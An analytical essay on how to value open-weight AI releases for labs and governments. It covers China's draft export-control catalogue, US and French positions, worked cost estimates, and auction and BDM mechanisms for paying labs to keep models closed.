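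On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries would ban exports outright and 17 would require a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing.

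One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of the most advanced large models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough to require a licence:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights.
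- The model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The entry covers source code, designs and methods of speeding up a model as well as the weights.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained ones used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models meet the second test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The third test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place for safety, training efficiency or volume of use might count.

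The registration rule took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company has to register with MOFCOM before it transfers listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a rule. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract. This may be meant to include open releases, but exporters have to judge that for themselves.

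Companies that release a model openly would get easier treatment than those that sell the weights to one foreign customer. Technology that is already public, through open release or a published paper, would need no licence. MOFCOM told reporters that open-sourcing restricted AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing" and could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported it.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
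|---|---|
| Through an API or app | No licence |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |
| As weights in a new open release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As weights handed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes three steps for an ordinary licence: a first decision within 30 business days, negotiation with the buyer, and a second decision within 15 business days. If officials use all the time allowed, the process takes at least nine weeks. Nobody knows how long an automatic licence would take, because China has never issued one for technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

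The difference matters to a developer whose model is good for only six to nine months before the next generation arrives. A nine-week wait would use roughly a quarter to a third of that time, and a two-week wait less than a tenth. Moonshot took 12 days to go from selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API to publishing the weights, so it could perhaps fit a two-week wait for a licence into its usual schedule.

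The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article, posted on 3 December, still treats the announcement as a draft. Registration is already compulsory, but the easier treatment remains a proposal until MOFCOM issues a final catalogue and the procedure for automatic licences.

### What the draft implies about costs and gains

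China's government proposed licences for open releases despite their drawbacks, which shows that it expects at least some releases to harm China. Licensing would take officials' time and slow developers down, and the proposal has already unsettled foreign users. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam warns that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases. That uncertainty is a real drawback if China wants other countries to depend on its models.

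Beijing may still think that open release does more good than harm overall. Suppose Chinese developers want to publish ten leading models a year, and each would bring the country a gain of 20. Nine would do harm of 5 each, and the tenth, which is unusually good at attacking computer systems, would do harm of 60. Publishing all ten is worth 200 − 105 = 95. A licensing requirement that reduces the gain by 1 for each model and stops only the tenth is worth 9 × (20 − 5) − 10 = 125. The government does better with licensing even though the total gain from release is almost twice the total harm. It would have the same reason to require licences if harm were larger than gain on average, so we can't tell from the draft alone which of these Beijing believes.

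The proposed treatment of open release is more informative. Officials would probably not offer automatic licences and leave published technology alone if they believed that most releases did net harm. Colville thinks the priority is monitoring rather than obstruction, but notes that MOFCOM could later use the same system to delay or block particular models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes a similar view. The power to refuse a licence is worth having even if Beijing never uses it, because a release cannot be undone and later models may be more dangerous.

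For some technology, the draft does show that officials expect more harm than gain from exports. It would ban exports of AI systems that exceed a set level of performance at generating and disguising malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. MOFCOM explained that criminals or hostile groups could use them against China as well as other countries. Even here, Beijing would probably give up little, since few foreign customers would choose a Chinese model for that ability alone.

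Developers' behaviour since October fits a selective policy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November, nineteen days after the draft. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen, but it had also withheld those of Qwen3-Max long before the draft, apparently for business reasons. Some of the cyber changes may also be a response to foreign pressure, after criminals used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

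### The United States

The American government's clearest statement on open models is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It left developers to decide whether to release their models, and proposed to help mainly by giving start-ups and universities easier access to computing power.

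The United States has less to gain in independence than other countries because its own companies make the best closed models. An American open release mainly helps it win users who would otherwise build on Kimi or Qwen. The mid-October releases gave those users several Western open models to choose from, so another of similar quality would win few of them.

The US government can also seek influence without releasing model weights. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 industry consortia that will offer foreign buyers complete packages of American technology, from chips to finished applications, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The consortia get priority in export licensing and help finding federal finance. A country that buys such a package depends on American suppliers for repairs, updates and new chips, which gives Washington more leverage than a free download would.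 An estimate of what the United States gains from releasing weights should therefore compare release with the best alternative, including this programme.

The release of K3 revived a debate in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open models, AKE reports. Part of the case for restricting them concerns distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training, and attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. American officials later spoke of investigating Chinese AI companies and perhaps imposing sanctions. MOFCOM replied that the United States was politicising trade and sanctioning Chinese firms on fabricated grounds.

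If the accusation is right, Anthropic paid for some of the work behind Moonshot's models, and Moonshot's release passed the result to Anthropic's competitors. That would strengthen the American case for sanctions, but it would have little effect on what Moonshot gains by publishing a model it already has. The threat of sanctions could greatly reduce that gain, because American cloud companies sell K3 and share the revenue with Moonshot.

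The lab that is short of chips gains $60 million a year by releasing its model, because it collects $120 million in fees on hosting firms' sales of $400 million and gives up the $60 million it would have made with the model closed. If American hosting firms made $280 million of those sales and sanctions stopped them, the fees would fall to $36 million. If sanctions also cut the profit on the closed model to $40 million, the lab would lose $4 million a year by releasing and might stay closed without being paid. It might still release the model for the reputation or because its government encouraged it.

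An outright US ban on open weights would face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosting firms look like one such chokepoint for models of K3's size, since few customers can run these models on their own machines.

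### France

France's main interest is independence, and its support for Mistral reflects that. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has held shares in the company since its early funding rounds. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models and software on infrastructure that France controls.

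None of this support depends on Mistral publishing weights. The armed forces need a model they can run on French machines, and Mistral can deliver it under a private contract. The French state backed the company when Mistral Large 2 was free only for research, and continued to back it when Mistral sold access to stronger models without releasing them. Publishing does let a town council or a small company use a French model without negotiating a contract, and it may raise Mistral's standing abroad. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain from having a French supplier.

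If that is right, a buyer could make France an offer that costs very little. Mistral could agree to keep a model closed to everyone else but give the French government, and perhaps other European governments, a private copy of the weights, so that they keep most of their independence. Each copy would be another place from which the model could be stolen, so the buyer would have to weigh that risk against the lower price. The offer would be worth less to Beijing, which can already get a copy from a Chinese developer if it wants one.

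### Three ways to put a figure on the gain

An estimator can start from what a state spends, but governments, like Nvidia with its planned $26 billion, seldom pay for openness alone. If a state gives a developer €200 million to build a model and the developer then publishes it, the state may have wanted jobs, a domestic supplier or military uses, and might have paid the same for a closed model. To value openness, the estimator needs a payment that depends on publication. A state that offered €200 million for any model, and another €10 million if the developer published it, would value openness at €10 million or more.

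The closest real example is the US National Science Foundation's award of $75 million in August 2025 to Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. Nvidia contributed another $77 million. The government's share comes to $15 million a year over the project's five years. The grant required openness but also paid for building the models, so the part that pays for openness alone must be smaller. The grant also pays for models that scientists can study in every detail, including the training data, which developers like Moonshot don't publish.

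Another approach is to look at what a state gives up when it restricts release. Suppose open models bring China $1 billion a year in prestige and influence, and a two-week wait for each licence would lose 5 percent of that. A government that imposed the wait would have to value the control it gains at $50 million a year or more, and one that stopped all releases would have to value it at $1 billion or more. The draft rule is much closer to the two-week wait than to a ban.

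This calculation needs the $1 billion as an input, but that is the figure the estimator set out to find. The choice alone shows only which of two unknown amounts is larger. Governments also restrict exports for reasons unrelated to the harm from any one release, such as gaining something to trade in negotiations, and they don't always enforce the restrictions they announce.

The last approach is to ask citizens what prestige is worth to them. Economists have done this for sport. Giles Atkinson, Susana Mourato and colleagues (2008) studied London's bid for the 2012 Olympics in *Are We Willing to Pay Enough to 'Back the Bid'?* They described the Games' possible intangible effects, good and bad, including national pride, inspiration for children, crowding and disruption, then asked people in three cities how much their household would pay for London to host. The average was £22 a year in London,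 £12 in Manchester and £11 in Glasgow. Scaled up to the whole country, the total came to about £2 billion.

Respondents didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, and people in such surveys often offer more than they would really pay. Prestige was also only one of the items described, and Londoners may have offered more because they expected better sports facilities nearby. Most importantly, the total doesn't measure what the government was willing to spend. By 2007 the government had set a public budget of about £9.3 billion, more than four times the survey's figure, partly because it also wanted to redevelop a poor area of east London.

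A survey about AI would run into all these problems, and small amounts per household would add up to huge totals. China has about 490 million households. If each would pay 5 yuan a year for the country to have the most admired open model, the total would be about 2.5 billion yuan, or $365 million. If the average were 6 yuan, it would be about $440 million, and few people know their own preferences well enough to choose between 5 yuan and 6. The survey would also have to isolate the value of openness. It could ask half of the respondents to value a closed Chinese model that is the world's third best, and the other half to value the same model with its weights published. The difference between the two averages would be the value of openness.

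A government's decisions also reflect its leaders' values, which may differ greatly from the average citizen's. A survey of Chinese households would underestimate how much Beijing values open release if Xi cares more about prestige than they do, and overestimate it if he cares more about control.

### Ranking and bounding what a state gains

Choices can rank a state's gains and set limits on them even when no method gives a believable price:

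| Choice | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Beijing let Moonshot publish K3 weeks after discussing limits | Expected gain to China at least matched expected harm |
| Beijing lets Alibaba and ByteDance keep their best models closed | Publishing would gain the state less than it would cost the companies, plus the trouble of forcing them |
| The draft would ban exports of some tools for making malicious code | Expected harm from these tools exceeds the gain |
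| Paris backs Mistral whether or not it publishes a given model | France values having Mistral more than any one release |

Beijing lets Alibaba and ByteDance keep their best models closed. If the prestige and influence from an open release were worth billions to Beijing, it could order Alibaba to publish its flagship and compensate the company. Suppose that publishing would cost Alibaba $100 million a year. Beijing's inaction then suggests that it values the extra prestige and influence from that model at less than about $100 million a year, plus whatever it would pay to avoid the political trouble of giving the order. But officials may never have considered such an order, or may have thought that Moonshot and DeepSeek already supplied enough open models. In the latter case, the state would gain more from another release if those two stopped publishing theirs.

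A limit like this is less precise than a survey's $365 million, but it rests on what Beijing did when something was at stake. It also helps a buyer more than a precise figure with no basis. If the limit is $100 million, a buyer with a budget of $20 million needs better evidence before making an offer, while a buyer with $500 million can probably go ahead.

Ranking each state's gains is easier still. China probably gains most from the influence that comes with wide use of its models, then from prestige, and least from independence, which it would have without releasing them. France gains mainly independence, and would keep most of it if Mistral stopped publishing. The United States gains mainly by winning users back from Chinese models, so its gain would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing, while China's might grow if American developers stopped. A buyer negotiating with both governments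 to end open releases should therefore expect the American price to fall once China has agreed, but shouldn't assume the reverse.

### Where governments and their developers disagree

Moonshot publishes weights partly because it is short of chips and wants fees from American cloud providers. Beijing also wants the foreign income from such fees, but it wants to keep the technology at home. A services-trade plan that eight Chinese departments issued in November 2026 encourages AI companies to sell abroad while preventing technology from leaking out, according to the Hong Kong news service ET Net. A closed model sold through an API meets that aim better than published weights do.

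The draft catalogue also gives companies a mild incentive to keep weights closed, because selling API access to a restricted model needs no licence. That helps Alibaba, which has its own data centres, more than it helps Moonshot. The government could accept a closed K4 more easily than Moonshot could. MOFCOM also promised extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated. It can offer such help only with technology that isn't already free to everyone.

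American companies and their government disagree too. Nvidia profits from chips that run Chinese open models as well as American ones, so it would lose if Washington barred the Chinese models. Some officials, however, want foreign customers to use American models and chips together.

These differences affect whom a buyer has to pay to keep a model closed. Suppose releasing a model would gain its developer 60 and bring its country prestige and influence worth 25, but also do security harm worth 40. If the government counts the firm's profit in full, it gains 60 + 25 − 40 = 45 from the release. It would accept 45 to keep the model closed and could order the developer to comply, while the developer would ask for 60 if the buyer approached it directly. If the harm were only 10, the government would gain 75, and a buyer who paid the developer 60 would still have to pay the government another 15.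 Otherwise, the government might ask the developer to publish the model anyway, or ask another company to publish a similar one.

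## Adding up the parts: worked estimates and their errors

An estimator can add the gains from sales, recruitment and adoption if each figure covers the same release and year and is measured against the same alternative. In the estimates below, that alternative is keeping the model closed and selling access to it.

### A lab that is short of chips

For the invented lab that can't serve all its customers, the parts are as follows, in millions of dollars a year:

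| Part | Central | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and fees | 60 | −40 | 100 |
| Recruitment | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Developers' dependence | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Costs of release | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| Total | 100 | −50 | 235 |

The 60 for sales and fees is what hosting firms pay the lab (120) minus the profit it would have made with the model closed (60). The 30 for recruitment is the saving from 200 researchers who accept 15 percent less pay, assuming that a closed lab would also stop publishing papers. Dependence covers only customers who later buy something else from the lab, such as help adapting its models, because the top row already includes sales of the model itself. The costs are documentation, extra safety testing and legal risk.

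By the central estimates, the lab would need at least $100 million a year to keep this model closed. The low and high totals are less useful because adding up each column exaggerates the range. The total reaches −50 only if all four parts come out at their worst in the same year. If each part independently has a one-in-ten chance of doing that badly, the chance that all four do is one in 10,000.

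A common rule for unrelated errors is to square each part's distance from its central figure, add the squares and take the square root:

downside = √(100² + 20² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 104

upside = √(40² + 30² + 60² + 5²) ≈ 78

This gives a range of about −4 to 178. The rule works best when errors are equally likely in both directions, which isn't true here, so the result is only a rough guide.

The parts are also partly related. Reuters reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting would cut Moonshot's fees from American hosting firms, scare off foreign developers and perhaps make recruiting harder, so three parts would fall together. Other parts move in opposite directions. A lab that charges hosting firms 40 percent probably won't also earn 80 from developers' dependence, since the fee makes the model more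 expensive to build on. The true range probably extends below −4 but stops short of 178.

Since a lab with a negative total stays closed without being paid, its lowest possible price is zero.

### How much depends on chip supply

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Total gain |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The lab can rent all the chips it needs | 0 |
| Hosting firms pay 20 percent of their revenue, not 30 | 60 |
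| Hosting firms pay 40 percent | 140 |
| Researchers accept 5 percent less pay, not 15 | 80 |
| Dependence brings in nothing | 80 |
| Dependence brings in 80 | 160 |
| Costs of release double | 90 |

Chip supply alone can remove the whole gain. If K is what the lab would sell with the model closed, at a 40 percent margin, the total is

120 − 0.4K + 30 + 20 − 10 = 160 − 0.4K.

If the lab has few chips, the sales it could serve itself (K) are $150 million and the gain from releasing the weights is $100 million. The gain falls by $10 million for every additional $25 million in K and reaches zero when K is $400 million.

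An estimator who sees a 30 percent chance that the shortage will end would do better to quote two prices, 100 if it lasts and 0 if it ends, than to report the average of 70. The lab would turn down an offer of 70 if the shortage lasted, and the buyer would waste the money if it ended. The estimate should also say which evidence would decide between the two prices, such as whether the lab is still turning away subscribers.

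The difference grows over a longer promise. Suppose the lab agrees to withhold its leading models for three years, takes payment at the start of each year and discounts later income by 20 percent a year. If the shortage lasts all three years, the price of the promise is 100 + 83.3 + 69.4, or about 253. If the yearly gain falls from 100 to 40 in the second year and zero in the third, the price is about 133. A contract that lowers the payment as the lab gets more chips would avoid the need to guess how long the shortage will last, though the buyer would need to see the lab's rental agreements.

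The 40 percent margin is also uncertain. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* describes Chinese AI companies charging so little that their losses grow as they gain users. A lab that lost money on every customer would save money if they moved to a hosting firm. But it could also stop selling access without releasing the weights, so staying closed is worth at least zero. Sales and fees would then come to at most 120, and the total gain to at most 160. If the lab keeps serving customers at a loss because it expects to earn money from them later, that future income belongs in the value of staying closed.

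### A firm that earns its money elsewhere

A company like Meta needs an extra row for cheaper AI and for improvements that outsiders make. It also has more than one model to consider. These invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, compare publishing a model that is one step behind the company's best with publishing the best one:

| Part | Model one step behind | Best model |
|---|---|---|
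| Cheaper AI and outside improvements | 100 | 200 |
| Sales and fees | −50 | −800 |
| Recruitment | 10 | 20 |
| Developers' dependence | 20 | 30 |
| Costs of release | −20 | −50 |
| Total | 60 | −600 |

The signs of the totals match what Meta did in October 2026, when it published Muse Spark Open and kept Muse Wonder closed. Their sizes are much less well supported. The evidence for the top row is so indirect that the older model's value there could be anywhere from 20 to 300, which would put its total between −20 and 260.

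Even the higher figure, $60 million, is small for Meta, which plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. A payment of about 0.04 percent of that budget would hardly affect Meta's accounts, so its price may depend more on Mark Zuckerberg's beliefs than on any row in the table. If he would give up a sum equal to 0.1 percent of the budget to spread AI more widely, a goal he argued for in his August essay, that would add $145 million to the price, more than twice the rest of the estimate.

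Meta's releases give some evidence of how strong this conviction is. Meta sold access to Muse Spark for six months before publishing a version of it, and it hasn't published Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg seems willing to give up something for openness, but less than Meta would lose by giving away its strongest model.

### Putting limits on a state's gain

Governments don't sell prestige or influence, so most of the numbers in a similar table for China would be made up. Judging instead by Beijing's past choices, its gain from one more leading open model is probably greater than the harm it expected from Kimi K3 and less than the cost of making Alibaba publish its flagship model.

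Offering the government something it wants can narrow these limits. Suppose the United States offers to license exports of advanced chips if Chinese labs stop publishing their leading models for a year. If Beijing refuses 50,000 chips but accepts 200,000, it values its gain from a year of releases at somewhere between the two, and we learn this without having to put a dollar value on prestige. The refusal could be a bargaining tactic, though, and the chips might help China build stronger models, which is why Washington restricts them.

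China's licensing decisions should soon provide better evidence than its draft rules of how officials weigh the gains and harms of open release. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft covers models with 2 trillion or more, so many future flagships would need a licence. If officials approve open releases of these models within days, they probably expect more gain than harm. If they hold one back, the estimator should look for other motives before attributing the decision to the model's risks, because a government can also use its export list to gain leverage in a dispute. The Straits Times notes that Beijing added algorithms to its list in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

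### Checking the result against what firms do

An estimate should account for a firm's past decisions, including its decision to close a model or charge a fee. Moonshot's change of licence is a good test. The earlier Kimi licences required no payment from hosting firms. If the invented lab charged nothing, its sales and fees would come to −60 and its total gain to −60 + 30 + 20 − 10 = −20, so it should have kept its model closed, yet Moonshot published K2.

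The likely mistake is applying a famous lab's sales to a little-known one. Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted little interest, so a closed K2 might have sold very little. If the invented lab could have sold only $20 million with its model closed, it would have given up $8 million in profit by opening it, and its total gain would have been $32 million even without a fee. By the time of K3, programmers knew the Kimi models and Moonshot had much more to lose to hosting firms, which could explain why it began to charge them.

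This explanation fits the facts partly because one of its inputs was adjusted to make it fit. Predicting Moonshot's next decision is a harder test. If Moonshot obtains many more chips, the estimate implies that it will wait longer before publishing weights, ask for a larger fee or keep its next model closed. If it instead publishes a much stronger model at once with no fee, the estimate must be missing a large gain.

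An estimator also has to get the licence terms right, and accounts of Meta's licence differ. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* says a company needs a separate agreement only if it sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year, much as under Moonshot's licence. Lambert describes a threshold of $20 million a month that applies to any company deploying the model. If Financial Express is right, Meta is charging competitors that sell its model but not ordinary businesses that use it, which fits a plan to make AI cheap for most users better than Lambert's version does. The two accounts imply different gains, so an estimator should check the licence itself before using either.

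The Chinese draft rule wouldn't restrict technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives labs a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. A lab that publishes in late 2026 may be avoiding a future licence, so a rushed release is poor evidence of what the lab gains in an ordinary year. Moonshot doesn't seem to have rushed Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose open weights came out 12 days after the API, about the same gap as for K3.

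We can learn even less from a company's silence. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Meta wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta may not have decided, or it may have decided and seen no benefit in telling its competitors.

### Common errors and how to spot them

**Adding revenue or valuation to adoption can count the same gain twice.** Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that people familiar with the matter expected Moonshot's recurring revenue to double, to $2 billion a year, by December 2026. Investors who valued the company at about $50 billion were already paying for those sales, so an estimate that includes the sales can't also add the rise in valuation.

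An estimate may be counting the same gain twice if its total mixes yearly income with one-time sums, or if the total moves with the stock market while use of the model stays the same. Double counting can also happen on a smaller scale, when a company that tried the free model and then bought API access appears under both sales and dependence. Assigning each customer to one row prevents this.

Some of the gain credited to openness may come from the model's quality. Björkegren notes that closed models tend to be closer to the frontier, and that Chinese labs tend to publish weights while many American labs don't. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore also compares countries and levels of ability.

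Evidence that dates from before the weights were available is a warning sign that an estimate credits openness with too much. *Kimi's Tightrope*, a post by Graham Webster and Kevin Xu from the day Moonshot published K3's weights, mentions that the model had already made the front page of The New York Times that month, while Moonshot was the only company selling access. K3 would have been famous even if Moonshot had not released its weights. ChinaTalk argues that openness won Chinese labs global adoption and brand recognition at the cost of revenue, which is probably true of their earlier models.

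**Using sales from a crowded market to value the last open lab.** The warning sign is an estimate that uses sales from 2026, when many labs published good models, to value a promise that takes effect after the other labs have stopped. Suppose the other open models disappear and hosting firms' sales of the invented lab's model double to $800 million. A lab short of chips would collect $240 million in fees and could still sell only $150 million itself, so its total gain from openness would rise from $100 million to $220 million. A lab with enough chips could sell all $800 million itself at a profit of $320 million, so its total gain would fall from zero to −$40 million, and it would keep its weights closed unless paid.

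**Adding firms' profits to the state's gain.** The release in the earlier example gained its developer 60 and its government 75 (60 in profit and 25 in prestige and influence, minus 10 in harm). Adding the two gives 135, which counts the profit twice. If the government counts only the tax it collects, say 15 of the 60, then the developer keeps 45 and the government gains 15 + 25 − 10 = 30, so the total is still 75. If the combined gain of the firm and the state exceeds the whole country's gain, that is the sign of this error.

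### Why a seller asks for too much

If a buyer asks a lab for its price instead of estimating its gain, and the lab expects payment, the lab has a reason to name more than it gains. A higher price brings it more money if the buyer accepts, and its only risk is that the buyer refuses.

Conservation economists face the same problem when governments pay farmers to protect wildlife on their land. Stoneham, Chaudhri and colleagues (2003), in *Auctions for conservation contracts*, write a landowner's best offer as

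best offer = true cost + (chance of acceptance ÷ how fast that chance falls as the price rises).

The second term is extra profit, known as an information rent, which the seller gets because only the seller knows the true cost. Suppose the lab's gain is 100, and it thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If it asks for a price b, the chance of acceptance is (300 − b)/300, and the formula becomes b = 100 + (300 − b), so the lab should ask for 200. At that price it gets a deal only one time in three but makes a profit of 100 when it does, whereas asking for 100 would never earn it a profit.

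A lab with no gain from release should ask for 150 under the same beliefs. Two labs whose gains differ by 100 would therefore ask for prices only 50 apart. A buyer who knew what the labs believed about its budget could work out their true gains from the prices, but it is unlikely to know those beliefs.

The lab might also back up its claim by publishing a small model to look more committed to openness, or by announcing a release date it would otherwise have left undecided. These steps cost little compared with a $200 million payment, so a buyer should give most weight to decisions the lab made before it expected an offer.

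### Letting chance set the price

Economists have a method that removes the reason to exaggerate. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1964. For an AI lab it would work like this:

1. The lab writes down the smallest payment it would accept to withhold the model.
2. The buyer draws a price at random from a range that both sides know.
3. If the drawn price is at least what the lab wrote, the buyer pays the drawn price and the lab withholds the model.
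4. If it is lower, there is no deal and the lab can publish.

The lab's answer determines whether a deal happens but not how much the lab receives. If its gain is 100 and it writes 200, it misses every price between 100 and 200, all of which would have left it better off. If it writes 50, it may have to accept 70 for something worth 100. With prices drawn evenly from 0 to 300, the lab does best by telling the truth:

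| Payment the lab writes down | Chance of a deal | Average payment if there is a deal | Lab's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 175 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 67% | 200 | 66.7 |
| 200 | 33% | 250 | 50.0 |

People often find the method confusing, including the researchers who have to explain it. *Explaining the BDM* recommends presenting it as a list of yes-or-no choices. The lab would say whether it would withhold the model for $10 million, $20 million and so on, and the buyer would pick one line at random and carry out the lab's answer. Each line is a simple offer, and the lab has no reason to lie about whether it would accept.

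In experiments, however, people's answers depend on the range of prices. Higher maximum prices tended to make sellers ask for more, according to *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*. In *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) fixed what the item was worth to each person, so every seller had a correct answer. The average asking price still rose each time they raised the top of the range.

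The reason is unclear. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* discusses the possibility that the range briefly changes what people want, in which case even an honest answer would depend on the numbers the buyer chose. A lab with a finance department might be harder to sway than the participants in an experiment. But it also has to guess the value of things like reputation, so its managers might raise their estimate of what openness is worth if the range reached $500 million. A buyer could ask different managers using different ranges, and distrust the answers if they rose with the range.

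### Reverse auctions

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by lowering their bids, rather than buyers competing by raising theirs. The buyer takes the cheapest or best-value offers, so a seller who asks for too much may lose the contract.

Stoneham and colleagues report the results of BushTender, a trial in the Australian state of Victoria. Ecologists visited landowners who were interested in protecting native vegetation, and 98 of them submitted sealed bids saying what they would do, such as fencing out livestock, and for how much. The government ranked the bids by

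value = importance of the habitat × expected improvement ÷ price

and accepted the best ones until it had spent its budget. It signed contracts with 73 landowners, covering 3,160 hectares over three years, for A$400,000.

If the government had offered everyone the same price per unit of habitat, it would have needed to pay about A$2.7 million for the same result, almost seven times as much. But with the original A$400,000, a fixed price would have bought only about 25 percent less habitat. The two comparisons differ so much because the last few units cost far more than the rest, so a fixed price high enough to attract the most expensive landowner overpays everybody else. Stoneham and colleagues also had to assume that landowners would make the same offers under a fixed price, and the bids included some information rent.

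*Exploring the cost effectiveness of land conservation auctions and payment policies* (Connor, Ward and Bryan, 2008) found the same pattern in a smaller South Australian auction, Catchment Care, which funded 17 of 29 bids for about A$139,000. It also found that much of the saving could come from scientific scoring, which helped the government choose better projects, and that the auction cost at least as much to run as the scheme it replaced. A buyer of AI restraint might also gain more from working out which models are dangerous than from clever bidding rules.

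Low bids can come from people who would do the same thing without being paid. In the Conservation Reserve Program, which uses an auction to pay US farmers to take land out of crop production, the owners who ask for least are often those who weren't going to farm the land anyway. Aspelund and Russo (2023) used satellite data to compare land whose owners had narrowly won with land whose owners had narrowly lost, and found that three out of four narrow winners weren't "additional", meaning that the payment hadn't changed what they did with their land.

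An auction among AI labs would attract the same kind of bid. A lab that already plans to keep its best model closed gives up nothing by promising to do so, and can underbid every lab that would otherwise have published. A buyer can use the estimates above to exclude models whose gain from release is probably negative, such as Muse Wonder or the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why a handful of bidders is too few

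An auction works only if some bidders lose. Suppose three labs would gain 30, 60 and 100 from open release, and the buyer needs only two of them to withhold their models. It can promise to pay each winner the lowest losing bid. A winner's own bid then doesn't affect what it receives, so the labs have no reason to exaggerate their gains. The labs with gains of 30 and 60 win and get 100 each. The buyer pays 200, more than twice the 90 the winners needed, but learns their true gains.

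If the buyer needs all three labs, no bid can lose, so each lab can ask for as much as it thinks the buyer will pay. This is the usual situation with open weights, because one lab that keeps publishing can undo most of the benefit of the others' restraint. Stoneham and colleagues describe the same difficulty in conservation, where a landowner who knew that the last colony of some plant was on her land could bid far above her costs. BushTender avoided this by not telling landowners how important their habitat was, but a leading AI lab can see from public rankings that its model is the best available.

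Leading labs release a new generation of models every six to nine months, so a buyer would have to hold repeated auctions, which makes things worse. In the Conservation Reserve Program, bidders learned the highest price the government would accept and began to ask for it. Four or five labs could also easily agree on high bids. Sealed bids make this harder, but with so few labs, each would soon work out who had broken the agreement.

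The buyer can't easily solve this by setting a maximum price. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that a cap below a seller's true cost will keep that seller out of the auction, which can raise the total cost of the programme. If a buyer capped bids at 50, the lab with a gain of 100 wouldn't take part, and its model may be the one that matters most. Keeping the cap secret can also raise bids. Connor and colleagues cite theoretical work in which bidders who are very unsure of the limit ask for so much more that the auction can do worse than a fixed offer.

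Random prices don't need competing bidders, but the method works only if the buyer accepts the result of the draw. In the example above, an honest lab with a gain of 100 gets no deal one time in three. A researcher with 500 participants can accept that, but a government trying to stop one dangerous release can't. If the draw came out at 90, the government would probably offer the lab more. The lab would expect this and write down a higher figure. It might also exaggerate because the buyer would remember its answer in later negotiations.

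A buyer facing three or four labs will probably do better by negotiating with each one and asking for evidence behind each row of the estimate. A lab that claims to be short of chips can show its rental contracts and waiting list, one that claims large fees can show what hosting firms have paid, and one that claims a hiring advantage can show the offers its recruits turned down. Labs will choose the documents that help them, but forging a contract with Amazon is much harder than naming a high price. The buyer can also tie part of the payment to figures that both sides will later see, such as what hosting firms earn from comparable open models, so that a lab gains less by exaggerating them now.
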